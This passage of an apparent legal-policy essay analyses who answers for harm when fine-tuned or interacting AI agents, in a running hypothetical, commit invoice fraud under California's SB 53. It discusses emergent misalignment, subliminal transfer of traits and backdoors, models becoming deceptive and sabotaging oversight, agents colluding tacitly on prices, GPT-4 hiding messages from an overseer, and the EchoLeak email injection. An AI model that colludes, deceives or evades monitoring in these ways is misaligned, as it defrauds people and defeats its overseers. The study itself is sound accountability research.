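- Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own attempts, also produced misalignment in OpenAI's o3-mini when the scores rewarded wrong answers. A score carries far less information than thousands of written answers, so the researchers suspect that training drew on something already present in the model.
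- Versions of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary ones after fine-tuning on wrong answers. With reinforcement learning, though, versions of o3-mini without safety training became substantially worse than the ordinary model.

The experiment with the toxic-character feature is good evidence that GPT-4o contained a mechanism for producing malicious answers, but it does not show that GPT-4o would have given such answers if nobody had interfered with it.

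Later work also finds that both the base model and the data affect misalignment after fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict its detailed alignment scores afterward. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that one selected 5 percent of a harmful dataset led to a misalignment rate of up to 60 percent, while a different 5 percent led to only 20 percent. Models broadly agreed on which examples were harmful, but the most influential examples differed between model families and sizes. The same letters might therefore be more dangerous in B than in another company's model.

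The collection letters did not necessarily cause B2 to steal. When Wang and colleagues used human-written data instead of synthetic answers, broad misalignment appeared only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned one became slightly incoherent. Training that rewarded cheating on real coding tasks made models more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. The 44 prompts also tested conversation, not prolonged conduct such as months of false invoicing.

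An investigator could test the letters' role more directly by fine-tuning B again, once with all the letters and once without the deceptive ones, and then doing the same with a different base model. Anyone with the firm's training data could do this, because Developer 2 published B's weights. If only B with the deceptive letters commits fraud, the disposition came from the combination, and there is no natural way to assign all of it to either company. If both base models commit fraud after training on those letters, the data is the better explanation. The experiment assumes that B2 descends from B, which may itself need proof.

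The harm may also be easy to undo. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code by training the model further on about 200 benign examples. This counts somewhat against the firm, which could perhaps have corrected B2 with little extra training if it had tested the model before handing it over.

### Traits that pass from teacher to student

The firm might have found nothing wrong with its data even if it had read every line. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments on subliminal learning, a teacher model with some trait, such as a preference for owls, generates data unrelated to the trait, such as number sequences. A student model fine-tuned on that data can acquire the trait if it shares a base model with the teacher.

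The effect seems to depend on details of the text that a human reader would have no reason to notice. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises several explanations. One study found that the transfer depends on a few positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens, and that masking these tokens during training mostly removes it. Another found that some tokens are linked inside a model, so that making "owl" more likely also makes "087" more likely. A third found that the student learns an internal change similar to the one that instructions had produced in the teacher.

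The student's new trait may not match the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 colour preferences in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. The researchers gave a teacher one favourite colour, fine-tuned a student on the teacher's number sequences, and measured how much more likely the student became to name each of the 30 colours. Similar colours formed clusters in the results, and the student's preference for a related colour sometimes rose more than its preference for the teacher's favourite. An investigator who checks only whether the teacher had the same fault as the student could wrongly clear the teacher.

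Suppose the firm trained B2 on delivery schedules generated by another company's derivative of B, which had a tendency to commit fraud. Four companies would then have some connection with the theft. Developer 2 supplied the shared base model, the other company supplied the tendency, the firm unknowingly passed it on to B2, and the operator ran B2. If that derivative had been built on an unrelated base model, harmless-looking schedules would be a much less plausible source of the tendency. The original RAISE Act's distillation clause would probably not have helped in this case, since it concerned smaller models with capabilities similar to those of the model that taught them, not tendencies that pass between models of the same size.

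Preferences for owls and colours are very different from a tendency to commit fraud, but other studies have found that backdoors, hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input, can also pass between models in this way. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* also points out that the teachers in the preference studies all favour the trait in question, so it is unclear whether students acquire the preference or only a stronger association with the concept. A student could therefore become more likely to mention fraud without becoming more inclined to commit it. The paper mentions a method for recovering a teacher's hidden trait from the data it generated, which could help when the teacher is no longer available.

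### Whether the original developer should answer for modifications

The strongest textual argument for involving Developer 2 comes from SB 53's definition of "deploy", which includes making a frontier model available for "modification" and "copying". Publishing B's weights plainly meets that definition. If Developer 2 could foresee that someone would modify B and use it to steal a billion dollars, its deployment of B could materially contribute to that loss. B2's separate training doesn't break the causal link, because the deployment allowed modification.

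Earlier bills were more explicit. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 1047 describes a version in which a model's hazardous capabilities included those that would appear only after fine-tuning. An early New York State Senate version of the RAISE Act required a developer's testing procedure to assess whether someone could modify its model, or use it to create another foundation model, in a dangerous way. Developer 2 could argue that legislators deliberately left these provisions out of the final laws. But both final laws still contain the word "modification", and a general duty to assess foreseeable risk doesn't need to list every way the risk could arise.

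Opponents reply that the developer of an open-weight model cannot control what happens after release. *More on SB 53* asks whether an original developer must update its transparency report when an unaffiliated third party substantially alters its model. The developer may never hear of the change, and if it does, the modifier may be anonymous or refuse to cooperate.

This objection is a persuasive reason not to require continuous supervision of derivatives. But SB 53, as enacted, mostly avoids the problem. A developer must issue a new transparency report when it deploys a substantially modified model, and Developer 2 does not deploy B2 when someone else does. Developer 2's deadline for an incident report runs from when it discovers the theft. SB 1047 made a similar distinction. Its security and shutdown requirements covered only derivatives that the developer controlled, while its pre-release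 tests had to consider derivatives in general.

The objection is much weaker as a reason to end all responsibility at release. Developer 2 could not control B2, but it chose to publish B and knew it could not take the weights back. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, rejects the view that any fine-tuning should relieve the original developer of responsibility. He argues that this would amount to having no rules for open models, because a developer could add safeguards that are trivial to undo. Experiments on emergent misalignment give this worry some support, since fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can change a model's conduct well beyond the subject of those examples.

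A developer might answer that it could foresee fine-tuning in general but not this firm's collection letters. The large differences between subsets of one harmful dataset suggest that a particular derivative's conduct would be difficult to predict, but the range of likely conduct is easier to predict. Developer 2 could have fine-tuned B on several kinds of bad data before release and measured how often the resulting models committed fraud. If B had proved unusually easy to corrupt, B2's conduct would have been foreseeable for the purposes of a risk assessment, even though nobody could have predicted the specific letters.

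Some also worry that such duties would discourage open release. Supporters of SB 1047 replied in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that a developer could still publish a covered model after testing it and making a reasonable judgment about its risk. That bill could have prohibited a release that posed an unreasonable risk. SB 53 has no such prohibition, so the concern applies less to it. The risk assessments it requires place some burden on developers but do not prevent anyone from downloading B.

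The duties could also be shared. The European guidelines do this for large modifications, but B2 would fall far below their one-third threshold. One version of SB 1047 would have required developers that made fine-tuning possible to pass information to the companies building derivatives. By contrast, *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* describes an early draft under which a company building on Meta's Llama-3 400B would have had no duties of its own, and Meta would have been responsible for safety. That seems too generous to the firm in the invoice example, which chose the letters and was in the best position to test B2.

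SB 53 comes close to the same result on the narrow reading of "frontier developer", because it gives neither the firm nor the operator any duty. If Developer 2 could also disclaim all responsibility for B2, nobody would have to report the theft, even though B2 is a frontier model and its weights came from a company the act plainly covers. It is therefore better to read "pertaining to" as including incidents involving a derivative whose dangerous capability came mainly from the original model. Developer 2 would then have to file a report once it discovered the theft.

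## Harm from interacting agents of different developers

In the invoice example, one operator connected Models A and B and could have disconnected them. But agents from different companies also meet as buyers and sellers, as competitors, or when one reads a web page that another wrote. These agents have separate operators and no common scaffold, and nobody designed the combination. If their interaction causes harm, each developer may be able to point to tests in which its own model, running alone, did nothing seriously harmful.

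Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort the failures of such groups by the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal may fail to cooperate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude. For attribution, it matters more how one agent's conduct is connected to another's. Suppose four unrelated wholesalers each run a collection agent, and each agent uses a frontier model from a different developer. All four agents start sending false invoices to customers of the same payment service. This could come about in at least four ways:

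- One agent induces the others, perhaps by selling them a list of unpaid accounts that it knows to be fictitious.
- The agents coordinate by agreeing which of them will bill which customers.
- The agents react to each other without coordinating. Each one notices that a rival is collecting more money and changes its own billing to keep up.
- Many small acts add up. Each agent starts sending false invoices for its own reasons, and only the total is alarming.

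### Inducing an agent and answering its questions

Suppose the agent that knows the accounts are fictitious belongs to a wholesaler, and the agent that sends the invoices belongs to a debt-collection firm that accepts work from anyone. The argument from innocent agency still applies, since the collection agent believes the debts are real. But in the original example the operator had told B to take instructions from A, whereas here the collection firm set its own rules for accepting work and could have required proof of delivery. The wholesaler's agent supplied the lie, but it had much less control than A over what happened next.

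Inducement in this sense also requires some aim. If the wholesaler's agent publishes a wrong figure by mistake and the collection agent happens to read it, the two have interacted without inducement.

The connection is weaker when one model only answers another's question. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that an agent in one of its training runs had queried an outside chatbot. If such an agent later stole something, one could reasonably ask whether the chatbot had taken part in the theft.

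The wording of SB 53 suggests that a model that only helps another model usually does not engage in the conduct itself. For example, a chatbot that explains how to lay out an invoice contributes about as much as a textbook would. The item on weapons covers a model "providing expert-level assistance", while the autonomous-conduct prong requires a model to be engaging in the conduct. The legislature also dropped a draft that would have covered assisting a cyberattack, so it apparently left assistance out of this prong deliberately.

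The answer is less clear if the agent's question reveals its purpose. Suppose the agent asks which of fifty customers is least likely to notice that nothing arrived, and the chatbot ranks them. A human who gave that answer, knowing of the fraud and intending to help, would be an accomplice. Even if the chatbot did not engage in the theft, its developer's deployment of it might have contributed materially to the loss. That contribution could be enough on the literal reading of SB 53, under which the model that commits the theft can be another developer's.

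### What pricing experiments show about coordination

Most experiments on agents that coordinate or react to each other concern prices, which are easy to measure. Overcharging is not on SB 53's list of conduct, and price-fixing is an antitrust offence rather than theft, so even a billion-dollar cartel of agents would probably fall outside the autonomous-conduct prong. The experiments are still useful evidence of how agents with separate instructions can produce a harm that nobody asked for.

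In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two agents sold competing products for 300 periods. Each period, each agent set a price, then saw both prices and its own sales and profit. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not suggest cooperating. The agents could not exchange messages, and the researchers did not tell them that the competitor was a computer. When GPT-4 ran both agents, prices settled above the competitive level under two prompts, each run 21 times.

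A later version of the paper repeats the test with GPT-5.2, again in 21 runs. The average price over the last 50 periods was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. Buyers therefore paid about 22 percent more than the competitive price.

It is hard to say whether these agents coordinated. They never agreed on anything, but their written plans often mentioned avoiding a price war. To test whether the plans affected the prices, Fish and colleagues restarted the GPT-4 runs at early points and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agents then set substantially higher prices. They also tended to follow a rival's price cuts and increases for several periods. Economists call this tacit collusion, in which each seller avoids cutting its price because it expects the other to retaliate. A court that required an agreement would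 not find one here, because the two agents only reacted to each other.

Hammond and colleagues expect the distinction between explicit and tacit collusion to become less clear for AI systems, which can communicate in unfamiliar ways. In an experiment they describe, GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model undetected by an equally capable overseer 26 percent of the time. The lack of a visible agreement between AI agents is therefore weaker evidence against collusion than it would be between two human managers. Agents can also act alike without communicating during the event, because of a common cause such as similar training.

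#### Mixed populations

In the main experiments by Fish and colleagues, both sellers used the same model with the same prompt. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested sellers that differed from each other. Their agents used versions of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, and knew their own prices, sales and profits but not the formula for demand. The researchers made an agent "patient" or "myopic" by changing the period over which its prompt told it to maximise profit. They also varied model size and access to competitors' past prices, and tested an older trial-and-error algorithm called Q-learning.

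| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two myopic agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one myopic agent | 10% |
| One agent with more price data and one with less | 7% |
| One patient agent and one adaptive Q-learning program | 8% |
| Two patient agents, with 32 billion and 14 billion parameters | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
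| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Markets with the same kind of patient agent show increases of 22, 10 and 8 percent, depending on its competitor. A developer that tested its model only against copies of itself would find the 22 percent increase and might learn little about the other two. Attributing the 22 percent to either patient agent alone would also be misleading, since replacing one of them with a myopic agent cuts the increase by more than half.

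None of these pairings combines language models from different companies, so they are only indirect evidence about agents from different developers. The result for different model sizes suggests that differences between models don't necessarily prevent coordination. The larger model led by holding a high price, and the smaller one followed. An investigator could reasonably describe the larger model as the leader, but it could not have kept prices high if the smaller one had undercut it.

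The low figure for five sellers gives little reassurance about theft. High prices require restraint from every seller, because any one can win customers by undercutting the rest. Agents that send false invoices don't depend on each other's restraint, so adding more agents would not generally make the scheme fail.

#### The operator's choices

An operator can change the outcome without changing the model. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, compared different ways of connecting a model to a market where all buyers choose the cheapest seller. In one, the model reads the full price history, including its rival's prices, and sets a new price every period. In another, it reads a summary and issues a set of probabilities every 25 periods, from which software draws the prices. Two sellers with the full history could keep prices high,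 whereas prices moved towards the competitive level when both sellers had summaries.

The researchers also paired a seller that had the full history with one that worked from summaries and could not see its rival's prices. The seller with the full history set a high price, and the other learned how far to undercut it to win the sales. The high-priced seller occasionally cut its price briefly to collect some profit, or returned to the maximum. This pattern could keep both sellers' prices above cost. It looks much more like mutual adaptation than agreement, since one seller could not see the other's price. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning.

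They conclude that an audit of pricing agents has to examine how firms deploy them, as well as the prompts and the underlying models. Developers can fairly argue from this that if the same model competes in one set-up and keeps prices high in another, whoever chose the set-up bears some of the responsibility. However, the model can still have contributed materially to the harm.

Even simple programs can react to each other without coordinating. Hammond and colleagues mention two pricing programs on Amazon that responded to each other in 2011 until they had raised the price of a biology textbook to $24 million. Nobody had to pay that price, but a similar loop between agents with access to real accounts could be expensive.

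### Four losses of $300 million

Suppose each of the four collection agents takes $300 million through the payment service in the same two weeks, and no human reviews any of the invoices. The total loss is $1.2 billion. If the law counts each developer's model separately, none reaches the $1 billion threshold and there is no catastrophic risk to report. If it counts the whole event, the loss exceeds the threshold and all four developers may have contributed to it.

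The text of *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) favours counting the event, because it applies the $1 billion threshold to the loss from the whole incident and the definition does not require the developer's own part to exceed that amount. If it did, the words "materially contribute" would add little in a case like this, because every covered developer would have caused a catastrophe on its own.

A share of $300 million, a quarter of the total, is material on any ordinary view. Each share is also decisive here, because without any one of the agents the loss would have been $900 million, which is below the threshold. But a share should not have to be decisive. With a fifth such agent, the total would be $1.5 billion, and removing any one would still leave $1.2 billion. If decisiveness were required, all five developers would escape responsibility because the disaster was larger, which would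 be absurd.

Developers have a better argument from foreseeability. Developer 1 might have foreseen that its model could steal $300 million, but not that three competitors' models would do the same in the same two weeks. This argument is quite persuasive if the coincidence was a freak event, but much less so if the models are similar enough to fail together, a risk that Hammond and colleagues discuss as correlated failures. If Developer 1 knows that its model responds to a rival's rising income by inventing debts, it should also expect some of the rivals to be AI agents.

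Each developer may also know only about its own $300 million. A developer unaware of the other three thefts has not obviously discovered a critical safety incident, so California's reporting period may not have started. If all four stay silent, the Office of Emergency Services will have no reports from which to calculate the total. The payment service is better placed to see the total, and SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents, but the service would first have to work out that frontier models were involved.

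#### Very small shares

The same total could come from 4,000 agents that each take $300,000, or 0.025 percent of the loss. SB 53 concerns a developer's deployment of a model, and one model can run in many copies. If 1,000 of the agents use Developer 1's model, its deployment is again connected to $300 million of the loss. Developer 1's contribution should still count, even though each agent's share seems too small to be material.

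Agents sometimes cause harm together although no individual act is wrongful. Hammond and colleagues describe a test called GovSim, in which groups of language-model agents share a lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Of the 15 models tested, even the most advanced kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 percent of cases. An agent that catches a few too many fish has not stolen anything, and many lawful catches do not add up to a theft. The autonomous-conduct prong can cover the 4,000 collection agents only because at least some of what they did would have been a crime if a human had done it.

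### What can count as a single incident

Counting by event helps only if the four thefts are one event. Similarity alone should not be enough to make them a single event, because every false invoice that an AI agent sent during a year might then belong to one incident.

The First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) is a useful comparison from banking law. Federal rules required banks to report any cash transaction above $10,000. On 31 occasions, a customer, James McDonough, handed a teller two to four checks, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in one sum. The bank argued that these were multiple small transactions. The court treated each visit as one transaction because the regulation defined a transaction as a physical transfer of currency, and the teller had handed over the cash all at once.

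The court distinguished cases that look more like that of the four collection agents. In one, another appeals court had found no reportable transaction when a defendant sent several people to 19 bank locations to buy cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each. The developers could argue that separate agents acting in separate places cause separate incidents, even if they share a plan. But that ruling depended on a definition tied to the physical transfer of cash, and "incident" is a looser word. The banking cases were also criminal prosecutions, in which defendants have a strong claim to clear warning, whereas SB 53's penalties are civil.

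Another part of the banking statute helps the developers. It increased the punishment for violations that formed a pattern "involving transactions of more than $100,000 in a twelve-month period", so Congress expressly provided for adding up separate events. California's legislature could have written a similar provision for repeated AI thefts but did not. A "single incident" should therefore be narrower than a pattern.

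A sensible middle position requires a connection between the acts beyond similarity, such as a common plan or an earlier act that led to the later ones. On this view, the four ways the agents might come to steal lead to different results.

| What connects the four thefts | Case for a single incident |
|---|---|
| One agent supplied the false accounts to the others | Strong, because the later thefts depend on one act |
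| The agents agreed to divide the customers | Strong, because they carried out one plan |
| Each agent responded to a rival's rising income | Fair, if the responses followed closely and would not have happened otherwise |
| Each agent started independently | Weak, unless one event made all the thefts possible |

The exception in the last row could matter a great deal. Suppose a software update made the payment service approve invoices automatically for two weeks, and all four agents took advantage of it without knowing about each other. The faulty update and the resulting losses could be considered a single incident, since SB 53 requires an incident "involving" a model's conduct but doesn't require that conduct to be the whole incident. Another view is that the update only created an opportunity, like a broken lock that four unrelated burglars find in the same two weeks, which most people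 would probably call four burglaries. The text permits either answer, though the burglary comparison seems closer if the agents had nothing to do with each other.

Attribution is perhaps hardest when agents react to each other. An investigator would have to show that the later agents would not have stolen without the earlier thefts, and the order of the thefts is not enough to prove that. It would be easier to show if an agent had mentioned a rival's income in its plan and changed its billing the next day.

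### When one agent knows and another acts

Suppose a delivery company's agent, built on Developer 1's model, has recorded that none of the goods left the warehouse. A wholesaler's agent, built on Developer 2's model, bills the customers without checking, and the delivery agent never contacts it. The delivery agent has the knowledge that would make the invoices fraudulent, but the wholesaler's agent sends them. Unlike A in the invoice example, the delivery agent has not planned or instructed anything.

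If the law could combine them, the pair would have knowingly made false claims. *Bank of New England* is the best-known authority for combining knowledge. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. If three employees each knew a different part of the reporting requirement, the bank knew all of it. The First Circuit approved this instruction, reasoning that large companies divide information among their staff, and it thought a company should not be able to plead ignorance because no single employee had all of it.

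The bank objected that this would punish it for poor internal communication. The court answered that knowledge was only one element. The jury also had to find that the bank acted wilfully, either because an employee wilfully failed to file or because the bank as an organisation was flagrantly indifferent to its duties. So even in this case, adding up innocent fragments of knowledge was not enough to establish guilt.

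The doctrine also mattered less in this case than the instruction suggests, because there was evidence that one person had all the relevant knowledge. A former teller testified that a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once deliberately did not file a report because McDonough was "a good customer", though the jury acquitted the head teller of aiding the violations. Later courts have been more cautious about the doctrine. In 2010, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. rejected a collective-knowledge instruction in a civil fraud case against Science Applications International Corporation, a government contractor.

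The most serious objection to using the doctrine here is that the two agents have no common employer. The First Circuit reasoned that a corporation's acts are the acts of its employees, and that what they learn at work becomes the corporation's knowledge. The delivery company and the wholesaler are separate, and neither has a general duty to pass on what its agent finds. If one company ran both agents, a court could more plausibly combine what they knew and attribute it to that company, but it would not follow that either developer's model knew the invoices were false.

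Attribution would not be much easier if both agents ran the same developer's model. If the copies were treated as employees and the model as the company, everything that any customer had shown to any copy would count as the model's knowledge. A copy that repeated a customer's mistaken figure would then be lying whenever another copy had seen the correct one. Pooling the copies' knowledge is more defensible when they share a memory or exchange messages about the task, as OpenAI's agents did during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

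What an agent knew doesn't matter if SB 53 compares only its outward conduct with a human's. If knowledge does matter, the wholesaler's agent has not committed theft, although its failure to check deliveries might support a negligence claim against its operator.

### Many hands and group agents

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called a similar difficulty in government "the problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to identify who is responsible for it. Thompson argued for judging officials individually by what they contributed, rather than blaming only the person at the top or the group as a whole. He allowed excuses such as ignorance and compulsion in some circumstances.

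This approach works fairly well for the four developers. Each can answer for what its own model did and for what it should have foreseen, and none can avoid responsibility by blaming the other three. The approach is harder to apply to the agents, because it isn't clear what would count as compulsion for a model trained to be obedient.

Judging people one at a time can also miss harms that arise only from their combined actions. Suppose each of the four developers accepted a small risk that was reasonable by itself, and the risks were dangerous only because the models would fail together. Each developer might have a good excuse, leaving nobody to blame for the $1.2 billion loss. Hammond and colleagues warn of a similar diffusion of accountability among AI systems. This gap is tolerable for incident reporting, since a developer can file a report without being at fault, but it is a more serious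 problem for compensation.

In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organised group can be an agent in its own right, with beliefs and goals that it acts on fairly consistently. Part of their case is that a group's judgment can differ from what most of its members think. Suppose three agents run by different companies vote on whether to bill a customer, and all of them accept that an invoice is proper only if the customer ordered the goods and the goods arrived.

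| | Did the customer order? | Did the goods arrive? | Is an invoice proper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second agent | Yes | No | No |
| Third agent | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the group votes on the two factual questions and acts on the answers, it sends the invoice, although two of its three members think the invoice is improper. If the invoice is false, it seems wrong to attribute it to either member who judged against it. The first agent judged in favour but could not have sent it alone. Treating the group as the actor at least correctly describes how the decision was made.

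Critics reply that talk of a group's beliefs is only shorthand for talk of its members and voting rules, and that blaming the group can excuse the members. List and Pettit accept that individuals can be responsible alongside the group, so their account need not excuse anyone. SB 53 raises a separate problem because the group, like the whole invoice system, would have no frontier developer. Nobody would have to report the theft unless the law also connected the group's conduct to its members.

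The account also applies only to groups that have some fairly stable way of forming judgments and acting on them. Agents that have agreed to divide up customers might have one, particularly if they keep common records and settle disagreements by a rule. The sellers in the pricing experiments had no such procedure, so List and Pettit's theory gives little reason to count them as one agent, however high their prices rose.

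## What logs can show about which model acted

Establishing that Model A planned the invoice theft and Model B sent the invoices requires knowing what each model received and produced. In the original example, no single company has all of that information. Developers 1 and 2 each host their own model and see only its traffic. The operator runs the scaffold, another firm provides the email tool, and the customers have the invoices.

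### Who holds which records

| Record holder | Typical records | What they can prove | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that hosts its own model | Inputs, outputs, times, account and model version | Which model produced an output | What happened to the output afterwards |
| Cloud host | Machine rentals, network connections, disk copies | Who rented a machine and when it was running | What the machine was computing |
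| Scaffold operator | The trace, including messages between models | How one model's output reached another model or a tool | Whether a model was really the one named in the trace |
| Tool provider | Requests, login details and results | That an email or payment really went out | Which model wrote the request |
| Victim | Invoices, payments and server logs | The loss and when it happened | Usually everything about the model |

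These records are much stronger evidence in combination. Suppose Developer 2's log contains B's tool call for invoice 4,017 at 10:02, and the email provider's log contains a message with the same text three seconds later. Together with the customer's copy, these entries are good evidence that B's output led to that invoice. The email provider's log alone would prove only that the message came from the operator's account, which B, C, a script or an employee could have used.

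*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends logging the inputs and outputs of each component separately, including every model and the scaffold's filters and parsers. Each entry should have a time and an identifier for the component. In the invoice example, a trace that labelled every message "assistant" would hide which model, A or B, did what. The paper also recommends recording how an agent got access to a tool and the tool's state before and after use.

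Without such records, it can be impossible to tell a fault in the scaffold from a fault in the model. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that could let a malicious email lead the assistant to reveal private data. Microsoft fixed it in 2025. They could not determine from public information whether the underlying model mistook the email's instructions for the user's, or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. The scaffold's design was not public either.

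### How long the records last

Many of these records are deleted on a schedule. As of 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a usage policy violation. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default. The invoice scheme runs for months, so if the customers first complain in the fifth month and nobody has flagged the account, A's original plan may survive only in the operator's trace, which the operator might want to delete.

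Ezell and colleagues propose a default retention period for logs that developers extend when an incident needs investigating, with longer storage for agents that make purchases or financial decisions. That would have helped with the invoice theft, but it would also mean storing a great deal of other people's correspondence. The researchers accept that investigators' needs must be balanced against privacy and storage costs.

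The European Union's AI Act has a firmer rule for high-risk AI systems, whose providers and deployers must keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months. The rule does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and the high-risk categories, which include recruitment and credit scoring, would probably not cover a program that bills wholesale customers. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must document and report serious incidents, but the act does not require them to keep every prompt in case one occurs.

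A voluntary code of practice adds some detail for those providers. Its third draft, which Ezell and colleagues quote, called for an account of the chain of events behind an incident "as far as it is reconstructable". Under the final code, signatories keep their documentation of a serious incident for at least five years. That period starts only once a provider has noticed the incident, and by then the original logs may be gone.

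### Deleted records and self-hosted models

The operator of an open-weight model can choose not to keep records. B2, the software firm's derivative of B, runs on the operator's own servers, so Developer 2 has no log of it. If the operator deletes the trace, the email provider can still prove that the invoices went out, and any cloud host can prove that the operator rented hardware capable of running a large model, but neither can prove which model wrote the invoices.

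Investigators who seize the server in time may find the weights on its disk. They can then calculate the weight file's hash, a short string that changes if even one number in the file changes, and compare it with the hash of the file Developer 2 published. A match proves that the operator had an exact copy of B, but not that the copy was running on the day of the theft, since the disk could hold several models. B2's hash would not match, because the firm fine-tuned it, but its weights would probably be much closer to B's than to those of any unrelated model.

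If the exact prompts and outputs also survive, investigators can run the prompts through both B and B2 and use the probabilities each model assigns to possible next tokens to calculate how probable it makes the recorded output. Suppose B2 gives each token in a 100-token output a probability 1.2 times as high as B does. The whole output is then 1.2^100, or about 83 million, times as probable under B2. This is strong evidence for B2 over B, but it doesn't rule out another derivative that fits the output even better. It also depends on nobody having edited the recorded text.

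### Turning the records into a sequence

No standard procedure exists for working out what happened in an incident like this. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as nascent. But the order of the steps follows fairly naturally from what each one requires.

The investigators first preserve the records, because more are lost as time passes. They ask all five holders to suspend routine deletion, and they copy disks before anyone repairs them. This can conflict with containing the damage, since security staff often erase a compromised machine and reinstall its software as quickly as they can.

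The clocks on different systems then need aligning. If Developer 1's server runs 40 seconds fast, B may seem to have sent an invoice before A listed the customer. A message that appears in both the operator's trace and Developer 1's log shows the difference between the two clocks, to within a short network delay. Several such messages, spread over the run, would show whether that difference changed.

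Next, investigators connect each tool call to the output that produced it. This is easy if each request keeps the same identifier from the model to the email provider. Otherwise they have to match them by their text, which works badly if C reformats B's drafts or if B sends hundreds of nearly identical invoices. They should also check the provider's record of what the tool did, because the trace might contain a call that failed or that someone altered before it reached the provider.

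It makes sense to wait until then before confirming which version of each model was running, looking for the decisive step, and testing other explanations. In the invoice example, the other explanations include an employee who typed A's list by hand, an outsider with a stolen password, and a bug in the scaffold that dropped A's note that the goods had not shipped. Such a bug would change the case completely, because A might have reported the problem and B would still have sent the invoices.

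### Identifying a model from its answers

A model's name in a trace is weak evidence of which model was running. The operator may have requested "Model B" from a reseller that quietly substituted a cheaper model, and a developer may update a model without changing its name. Ezell and colleagues therefore want incident reports to give the exact version of the model and system, along with settings such as the random seed. If a report lacks this information, investigators can sometimes query the model itself.

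Model equality testing checks whether two sources give the same distribution of answers. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the suspect service and to a trusted copy of the model, then measures how much the two sets of answers differ. If the difference is larger than chance would usually produce, the tester rejects the hypothesis that the sources are the same. At the usual 5 percent significance level, a service that runs the same model as the trusted copy still fails about one test in twenty.

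The method misses a fair number of substitutions. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) tried tests on a million completions from five models, including compressed and watermarked versions. The test it favoured compares strings of text and had a median power of 77.4 percent with an average of ten samples per prompt, which means it missed a typical alteration almost a quarter of the time. The paper also applied this test to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and the test flagged 11 for giving answers distributed differently from those of Meta's published weights.

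A failed equality test does not show what the service was running, which may be a different model or only a compressed version of the right one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial resellers, therefore combines equality testing with fingerprinting, which is meant to identify a model from its characteristic answers. Both methods gave reason to doubt that one reseller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini were genuine. The audit also warns that passing an equality test doesn't certify a service, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

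A bigger problem for investigators is that these tests identify the model running today, which may not be the one that was running when the invoices went out last spring. An operator who expects an investigation could replace B2 with the original B in an afternoon.

#### Finding the base of a derivative

B2 should fail an equality test against B, since fine-tuning has changed its answers. Provenance testing is looser and checks only whether B2 descends from B. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test of whether the suspect's outputs are more similar to the candidate's than unrelated models' outputs are. The test requires only the ability to send prompts and read answers. On two collections with more than 600 models in total, 90 to 95 percent of the models it identified as derivatives were real derivatives, and it found 80 to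 90 percent of all the real ones.

The largest of those models had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model is likely to have. The reliability of a match also depends on how many candidates the investigator tries. Suppose a test detects 85 percent of true derivatives and wrongly flags 5 percent of unrelated models. An investigator who compares B2 with 20 possible base models, only one of which is right, should expect an average of 0.85 correct matches and 0.95 false ones, so more than half of the expected matches would be false. Download records or the firm's invoices could narrow the list before any testing.

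A newer test, *Stemma* (2026), needs more information about the source model, namely the scores it gives to possible next tokens. Investigators can get these scores if the source is open-weight or its developer cooperates. *Stemma* also assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect model or its interface to detect the test's questions and change the answers. That is reasonable to assume of a careless software firm, but not of an operator trying to hide a billion-dollar fraud. A match shows only that two models are related. It might not reveal which came first, or whether the firm fine-tuned B directly or started from somebody else's derivative of B.

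### Naming the responsible agent and step

Even when the sequence of events is complete, someone still has to find the step that mattered, and a trace of several months could run to millions of lines. Researchers have tested whether language models can find that step. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. People labelled each log with the agent responsible and the decisive error, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed.

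They tried three ways of using a language model as the investigator:

- The model reads the whole log at once and names the agent and the step.
- It reads the log one step at a time and stops when it finds a mistake.
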